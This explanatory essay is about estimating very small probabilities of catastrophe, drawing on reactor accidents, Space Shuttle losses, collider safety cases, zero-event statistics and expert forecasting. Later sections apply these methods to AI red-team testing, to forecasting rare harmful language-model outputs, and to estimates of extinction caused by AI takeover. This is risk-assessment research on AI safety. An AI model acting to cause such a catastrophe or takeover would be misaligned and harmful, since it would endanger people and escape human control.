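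The gap may also have shrunk. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used near misses to estimate the frequency of core damage, mainly in second-generation Western reactors. They found major improvements since Three Mile Island and a recent rate similar to the calculated ones. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* points out that most core melts happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors. Multiplying every modern estimate by ten would therefore be wrong. However, a new type of reactor has no near misses to check its estimate against.

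### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely such a loss was. The estimates in his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* range from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

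NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68 missions. The table compares this rate with estimates, most of which Benjamin and colleagues collected.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, according to Feynman | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Partial risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
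| Full risk assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | about 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |

NASA calculated the last figure near the end of the programme, by applying everything its engineers had learned to the Shuttle as it was in 1981. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps, mostly after the accidents, and ended up almost ten times lower. It also rose at times. Foam from the external fuel tank destroyed Columbia, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, an earlier change in how NASA applied that foam had increased the risk by about 80% because more debris hit the spacecraft.

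The retrospective figures are also estimates, and they may be somewhat too high. An earlier version, in a press report republished by collectSPACE, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 successful flights that came before Challenger, so either it was lucky or the true risk was lower.

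The record of other rockets gave a much better estimate of the Shuttle's total risk than its managers had. John Shannon, the programme manager in 2011, said that there had been "no way to know at the time", which is true of the particular faults. Feynman reports that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature solid-fuel rockets and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such boosters, so even at best the boosters alone carried a risk of nearly 1 in 50. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the other rockets had carried no crew.

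Feynman also estimated the risk from engine faults that nobody had discovered yet. The main engines had failed seriously 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per flight, which gave a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. NASA managers put the engine's total risk at 1 in 100,000.

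Benjamin and colleagues would like designers to routinely add a margin for unknown risks. They estimate that just before the Challenger flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. For new rockets, the ratio was about ten for the Soyuz family, which the Soviet Union developed in a great hurry, and three for the American Atlas. The Delta had almost no hidden risk because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an existing rocket. NASA's limit of 1 in 270 on the risk of killing the crew would therefore be much stricter if it covered unknown risks. With a ratio of five, the risk that designers calculate would have to be 1 in 1,350 or less.

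Rocket engineers learned these ratios from the rockets they lost. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as they fixed each fault that appeared. No one could learn this way from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

### A formula for flawed arguments

When scientists calculate that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening, they are assuming that their calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the possibility that it is wrong. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that":

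P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The scientists have calculated only P(X | A). Suppose it is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Nearly all of this comes from the second term. If the scientists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

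The same correction would make almost no difference to a calculated risk of 10%. It matters for tiny probabilities because practically any other value is higher than a figure close to zero. Ord and colleagues give this reply to people who object that an error could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than calculated.

To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so this is more like a minimum, although physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

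Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds, so that analysts can estimate each one separately.

- The *theory* may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old from how fast it loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces more.
- The *model* may leave out something important, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did with control-room instruments.
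- The *calculation* may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

The formula also applies to reactors. Suppose someone in 1975 had given the *Reactor Safety Study* a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and had put the core melt rate at 1 in 1,000 if it was. The combined figure would have been about 1 in 6,900, close to the lowest observed rate in the table of reactor accidents. These inputs benefit from hindsight, but neither would have been an unreasonable guess at the time.

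### Particle colliders

Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, some people worried that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

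Ord and colleagues discuss a 1999 study by Arnon Dar and others, a key part of RHIC's safety case, which put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. If a flaw meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk would be three in a million, or 1,500 times the study's limit.

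In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. They corrected for this by using what scientists know about when planets formed, and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

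The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. A 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave no probability and concluded that the risk was of no significance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 (one divided by a 1 followed by 40 zeros) in a talk at Oxford. Such a number applies only if everything in the argument is right. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is much larger, so no human argument is reliable enough to support a probability this low.

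Ord and colleagues also work backwards from a limit on the risk. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They find no argument that the chance is this low, and conclude that the physicists' safety report should not be treated as the final assessment.

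### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists developing the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread and kill everything on Earth. They understood the physics well enough to calculate whether this could happen. MIRI's essay on reliability engineering retells the story that Arthur Compton, one of the senior scientists, decided before seeing the calculations that he would leave the project if the probability was above three in a million.

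The source for this number is weak. The essay quotes it from online material that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the story goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton long after the war. In MIRI's version, the figure is also the highest risk Compton would accept, not an estimate of how likely ignition was.

A calculation like this shows either that the reaction could sustain itself or that it couldn't, so it does not naturally produce a figure of three in a million. If it shows that the reaction couldn't, P(X | A) is zero, and the whole risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, the bomb would have met Compton's limit only if the chance of igniting the air, given such a mistake, was below 0.3%.

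Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, did make a serious mistake a few years later, even though they were among the world's best and knew that an error could kill people. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, and it released 15 million. They understood the theory but left out of their model the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to provide most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

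### Is the correction just another guess?

The formula's obvious weakness is that it depends on P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this is for the LHC. In their example, a value of 1 in 1,000 gives a total probability of one in a million, while a value of one in a million gives two in a billion. A critic could fairly object that they have replaced a calculated number with one they made up.

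But anyone who uses the calculated number is also making a guess. Relying on "one in a billion" when the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed means assuming that the probability of catastrophe is well below one in a million even if the argument is flawed. That might be right, but it needs its own argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI to the Challenger disaster, replies more generally that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices.

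Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take calculated risks at face value. The best estimate is then about one in ten million (0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million), which is still 100 times the original figure.

Another objection is that the formula might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can show with complete certainty that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils because there is no plausible way for them to cause a catastrophe, whereas physicists had described in some detail how a strangelet might cause one.

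Someone can still misuse the formula by always putting 1 in 1,000 into both blanks, which gives about one in a million for every very unlikely catastrophe, however good the evidence. It is more useful to ask what a reasonable person would believe about the danger if nobody had made the argument. The accident record of older reactors gives a rough answer for a new one. For a collider, the answer depends mostly on whether there are other reasons to think it is safe.

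### What independent arguments add

A second argument for safety helps because both would have to fail. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when every argument is flawed, adding the second argument reduces the second term of the formula from one in a million to one in a billion.

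Giddings and Mangano built their LHC analysis this way. They argued that several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't decay, any that cosmic rays had made would probably have kept an electric charge, so the Earth and other bodies would have stopped them. The survival of those bodies would then show that such black holes are harmless. If that argument failed too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the combined arguments much stronger than any one alone.

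But the arguments can share flaws, just as two safety valves can share a clogged pipe. If a flaw that defeats one argument has a 10% chance of defeating the other too, perhaps because both rely on the same theory or measurements, the second argument reduces the risk only about tenfold, not a thousandfold. Three arguments by the same two authors are probably less independent than three by rival groups.

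Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that separate teams repeat the calculations and try to reach the same result with different theories and models. They also suggest that one team assess the risk while another argues that the danger is real, and that the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. If the analysis also predicts smaller, more common accidents, scientists can compare those predictions with the record. For instance, a reactor model that predicts one core melt in a million years might also predict how often a backup generator fails to start, which operators could check within a few years.

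## What a record with no occurrences can show

Operators can check a prediction about backup generators because generators fail fairly often. For most catastrophes there are no failures to count, only years or tests in which nothing happened. Such a record can still rule out high risks. If reactors of one design have run for 10,000 reactor-years without a core melt, the risk per reactor is very unlikely to be as high as 1% a year. But a clean record of N years can only rule out annual risks well above 1 in N, and new technologies have short records.

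### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has done 300 operations without seeing a particular complication. If the complication has probability *p* in each operation, and the operations are independent, the chance of no complications in 300 operations is (1 − p)^300. This is about 5% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 1% the *95% upper bound* on the risk.

To find the bound for any number of trials *n*, set the chance of a clean record to 5% and solve for *p*:

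(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, when *n* is above 30. The trials can also be years or flight hours.

The bound is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record, not the most likely one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that using upper bounds becomes more pessimistic when analysts combine several probabilities. If three independent safeguards have each passed 100 tests, multiplying their upper bounds of 3% puts the chance that all three fail at 27 in a million. Multiplying best estimates of about 1% each puts it at about one in a million.

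### What counts as a trial

AI developers also rely on clean records. Before releasing a model, they send it harmful requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning as the rule of three to calculate that 299 clean answers are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public test, has 520 prompts, which is more than enough.

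The same test is nearly useless for rarer harms. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without one, and a model that is twice as safe has a 77% chance. A clean result does little to show which of the two the testers have. Kaur finds that if a harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds that a model has that rate rather than half of it. Improving the test helps more than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of testers can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt shifts the odds that a model is dangerous about as much as 4,400 clean prompts shift the odds that its harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than half that.

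The same clean record can also support very different claims, depending on how the trials relate to the real danger. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps and an AI agent that has failed all ten tests at each step. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in the real world before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failed tests support a limit of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it only has to succeed once at each step, and the same tests support a limit of 10.

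*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will produce a kind of failure not seen before, so testers can stop once the bound is low enough. Like the rule of three, the bound holds only if the test inputs resemble the ones the system will get in use.

### When the starting assumption decides the answer

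Someone who needs a best estimate rather than a bound has to start with a *prior*, meaning a view about the risk before seeing the record. In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *s* events in *n* trials, this gives a probability for the next trial of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It works as if people had already seen one trial with the event and one without. The *Jeffreys prior*, a common alternative, puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1. It adds only half an event and half a non-event, which gives (s + 0.5) / (n + 1).

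Suppose a technology has been in use for four years without a catastrophe. The table shows each method's estimate of the risk in the next year, and how the estimates change with a longer record.

| Years without an event | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 202 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 20,002 | 0.03% |

(For four years the approximation 3/n fails, so the bound comes from the full formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4).)

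Both priors start at 50% a year, which hardly anyone believes about a real technology. An engineer might instead start at 1 in 1,000, and be as sure of it as if they had watched one event in 1,000 years. After the same four years, the engineer's estimate is 1 in 1,004. The answers differ by a factor of more than 150 on the same record, and nearly all of the difference comes from the starting beliefs.

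*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should put what they know into the prior instead of using a supposedly neutral one, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That is good advice when people know something, but if they disagree, as they do about AI, they will just disagree about which prior to use.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, describes a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the part of the prior they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They then use the complete prior that gives the most pessimistic result while still fitting that statement.

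Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a shutdown program has no dangerous fault, and it then passes 1,000 realistic tests. If it does have a fault, the worst case is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped the tests. The chance that the program fails the next time it has to act is then at most about 1 in 25,000. If the engineers are only 50% sure, it is at most 1 in 3,600. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 1,002. The engineers still have to justify the 90%, but it is one clear claim that other people can dispute.

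Assessors can also build up a record while little is at stake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research on releasing self-driving cars in stages, so that safe driving by a small fleet justifies a larger one. This works for car crashes, which kill a few people at a time, but it wouldn't work if the first failure could be the catastrophe.

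### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

By the rule of three, testing alone would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support the aviation regulators' limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Running many copies at once shortens the time, but not enough. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 75 million hours in 25 years. Even with no failures, the upper bound would be 1 in 25 million per hour, 40 times the limit.

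Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the early 1990s, shows how serious this problem is for software. It considers a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, or one in 10 billion hours. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

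Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method work. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how the failure rates of six experimental programs fell as programmers removed each bug. Reaching the target would require finding one last very rare bug in each program, which would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth finding. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

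Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule for someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After *t* hours without a failure, the program has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without one. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore very little evidence about the next million. An engineer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it before the tests began.

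The obvious basis for such a belief is the developer's past success, but that record is also short. If a company's last eight projects used the same method and all proved extremely reliable, the rule of succession gives a 9 in 10 chance that the ninth will be too. A 10% chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft, and few companies could show that even the first eight had met it.

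Extremely reliable systems may exist, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can demonstrate their reliability before they have been in use for a very long time. They also deny having set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what testing can show. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they accept that faster computers allow far more simulated testing. Butler and Finelli's own formula gives 16 days of testing for an extreme case, a program that has to act only once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test. But Littlewood and Strigini note that people then have to trust the simulator and whatever decides which answers are correct, and a faulty simulator can miss the same problem in every test.

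They advised being open about the gap between the requirement and the evidence. A regulator can refuse to allow the system, or accept a weaker requirement and defend that as a political decision about risk. In their view, a regulator should not demand one in a billion and then certify the system on evidence that can't support that figure.

### Near misses

A record with no accidents may include many events that could have become accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has collected such events since 1979, on the recommendation of the panel that reviewed the *Reactor Safety Study*. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts calculate the chance that each event would have led to reactor core damage. A fault counts as a *precursor* if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Several of the precursors the NRC lists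 for 2024 involved backup diesel generators that would not have worked, including one with an oil leak from a failed gasket.

Suppose 100 reactors of the type in the previous section run for 50 years without a core melt. That is 5,000 reactor-years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,700 a year for each reactor. Now suppose the operators also recorded one occasion when a reactor lost both grid and backup power, and engineers restored the supply in time. If such an event has a 20% chance of melting the core, the best estimate is 0.2 melts in 5,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 25,000 a year for each reactor. The upper bound falls to about 1 in 5,300, because the operators have now observed most of the steps that lead to a melt.

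The 20% still comes from the event tree. If the tree is wrong about what happens after a power failure, the precursor estimate is wrong too, and people may not recognize an event as a near miss if no tree includes it. Precursors replace part of the model with data, and the most useful ones are those that came closest to catastrophe, because they leave the least to be modeled.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

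If the frequency of asteroid impacts falls steadily with size, simple arithmetic can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones. Suppose a 100-year record has 1,000 events of size 1 or more, 100 of size 10 or more, 10 of size 100 or more, and one of size 1,000 or more. Each tenfold increase in size makes events ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, an event of size one million or more happens about once in 100,000 years, although the record contains nothing close to that size.

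The pattern may not continue. If events beyond size 1,000 become 16 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the answer is about once in 400,000 years. That error is tolerable, but there may also be a maximum size, or a threshold beyond which events become self-amplifying. For asteroids, physics gives good reasons to expect a smooth curve and a rough idea of what size of impact would be a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this depends on the system being purely physical, and they don't think the method carries over to AI.

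Extrapolation may also work for narrower questions about AI, such as how often a model will give dangerous answers once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing a bad answer, even if the model refused when testers tried it. Jones and colleagues measured this probability for a few hundred queries, took the ten highest, and extrapolated to the worst query in a much larger set.

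One forecasting method takes the query most likely to produce a bad answer and assumes that the logarithm of its probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who tested only the first 100 queries would probably have seen no bad answers.

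To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict how bad the worst of up to 90,000 others would be.

- The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.
- The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.
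- A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250 times.
- The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In these tests, a "bad answer" usually meant one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information as bad, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

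These are good results for events that the test set may not contain. But Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers try new questions when the old ones fail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They can measure rates of about 1 in 10,000 with only 500 samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

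Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. They find the prompts that give the most extreme results, search near them for worse ones, and multiply the probabilities of the stages. They warn that their figures apply to prompts generated in a particular way and are not estimates of what happens in real use. None of the three methods estimates the chance that somebody uses the model's answer to cause a catastrophe.

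### Borrowing a record from something else

When an event has no record and no smaller version, the remaining option is to use the record of something that seems similar. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tries this for human extinction caused by superhuman AI. The table gives the results for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest figure in the class |
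|---|---|---|
| Species that met a newly capable species | 6.7% | 67% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | 59% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.06% |

Depending on how Freitas-Groff combines and interprets the reference classes, the probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For example, an arithmetic mean of the classes gives about 4%, while a geometric mean gives about 0.03%.

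The choices within each class matter as much as the choice of class. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% risk for a species that meets a more intelligent one. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the others caused. The same fossil evidence therefore gives a risk of 6% when averaged over all eight species, and 0.1% when averaged over about 450 species of primate.

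No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior and gets a probability between 0.6% and 6.3%. The formula gives roughly the lower figure after 80 harmless inventions and the higher one after seven. The answer therefore depends on how many past inventions count as "threatening", and on whether nuclear bombs and nuclear power, for example, are one case or two. The choice of prior matters here too, since Laplace's rule would nearly double both figures.

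Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that people will just keep countering one reference class with another, but replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must accept to get a high or low number. That is a fair defence, because someone who says 1 in 10,000 has to explain why the fate of the mammoths is irrelevant, and someone who says 1 in 6 has to do the same for the chimpanzees. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all of these classes, and the exercise can't settle which number is right, but it is still useful for finding out what people disagree about.

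### Nobody is left to record an extinction

Human extinction poses a further problem because only survivors can read the record. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this point about particle colliders, and in 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom applied it to natural disasters, calling the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a giant impact. Intelligent life always appears on planets that escape, but has only a 10% chance of appearing on planets that are hit. On average, 50 planets escape and all have observers, while 50 are hit and five of those have observers. Only five of the 55 planets with observers, or 9%, therefore have an impact in their record. Observers who took these records at face value would estimate the risk at 9% instead of 50%. The underestimate is largest for the worst disasters, since those leave the fewest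 observers.

Critics deny that this should change anyone's estimate. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against the supposed bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Comparing the dangerous planets with a safer group of 100 illustrates the dispute. In the safer group, 90 planets escape, and one of the ten that are hit has observers.

- If observers take their own existence for granted, a clean record is almost worthless as evidence of safety. It occurs on 90 of the 91 inhabited planets in the safer group (99%) and on 50 of the 55 in the dangerous group (91%).
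- If they count their existence as evidence too, the comparison is between 90 planets out of 100 and 50 out of 100. That is exactly what they would have calculated if nobody had ever mentioned the shadow.

The disagreement is therefore about whether our existence is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that it is. If 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have wondered about it if he had died. But in a universe with enough planets, observers would exist somewhere under either hypothesis, so their existence proves little. Philosophers have not agreed on how to handle that case.

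For natural risks, the dispute may matter less than it seems. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's survival to put an upper limit on the total risk of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 10%. At 1 in 14,000, it would have been less than one in a million. They concluded that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three, with its 5% cut-off, gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 a year.

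They also examined whether observer selection could have distorted these limits and thought it unlikely. Their figures fit the extinction rates of other mammals, which are a useful check because humans can find the fossils of extinct species.

The limit covers only dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, roughly 2,500 times higher. A technology that nobody has built yet has a record of zero years, so its upper bound is 100%.

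## Asking people for very small probabilities

When a danger has no record, the usual way to get a probability is to ask people for one. Researchers call a structured procedure for doing this *elicitation*. Elicitation can draw on knowledge that no accident database contains, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question and combine the replies, especially when the probability is small. In one survey, a different version of the question lowered the public's estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

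### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the most elaborate exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 *superforecasters*, who had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. They first made forecasts privately, then spent months discussing and revising them in online teams. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, so FRI paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

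The table shows the median final forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the last row, the experts are the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

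FRI hoped that the discussions would bring the two groups together. Before they began, the median probability of AI extinction was 6% among experts and 0.5% among superforecasters, according to FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. By the end, the gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger doesn't put much weight on this change, because news about AI during those months might explain it.

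Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong about 2100. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long term. Some participants instead blame the format. In comments on FRI's announcement, they recall waiting more than a week for replies and arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous people.

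FRI then tried a smaller group with much more discussion. The 22 participants, about 11 on each side, spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and both groups barely changed their estimates. FRI also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the argument, but the best one it found was expected to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points by only about one point.

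The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that one of a wider set of disasters would happen within the next 1,000 years. That set included extinction and the loss of at least half the population. So the sceptics forecast 0.1% by 2100 mostly because they expected the danger to come later, not because they thought AI was safe.

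### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

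The four results are only weak evidence that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction. The results are closer to one surprise than to four, because whatever made AI better at mathematics probably helped with the other tests too. Both groups overestimated how fast climate technology would advance. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change.

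FRI also found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views of the long-term risks. Choosing the best short-term forecasters would therefore have done little to settle whether the chance of AI causing human extinction is nearer 3% or 0.38%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

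### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

FRI also asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, about the same dangers. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

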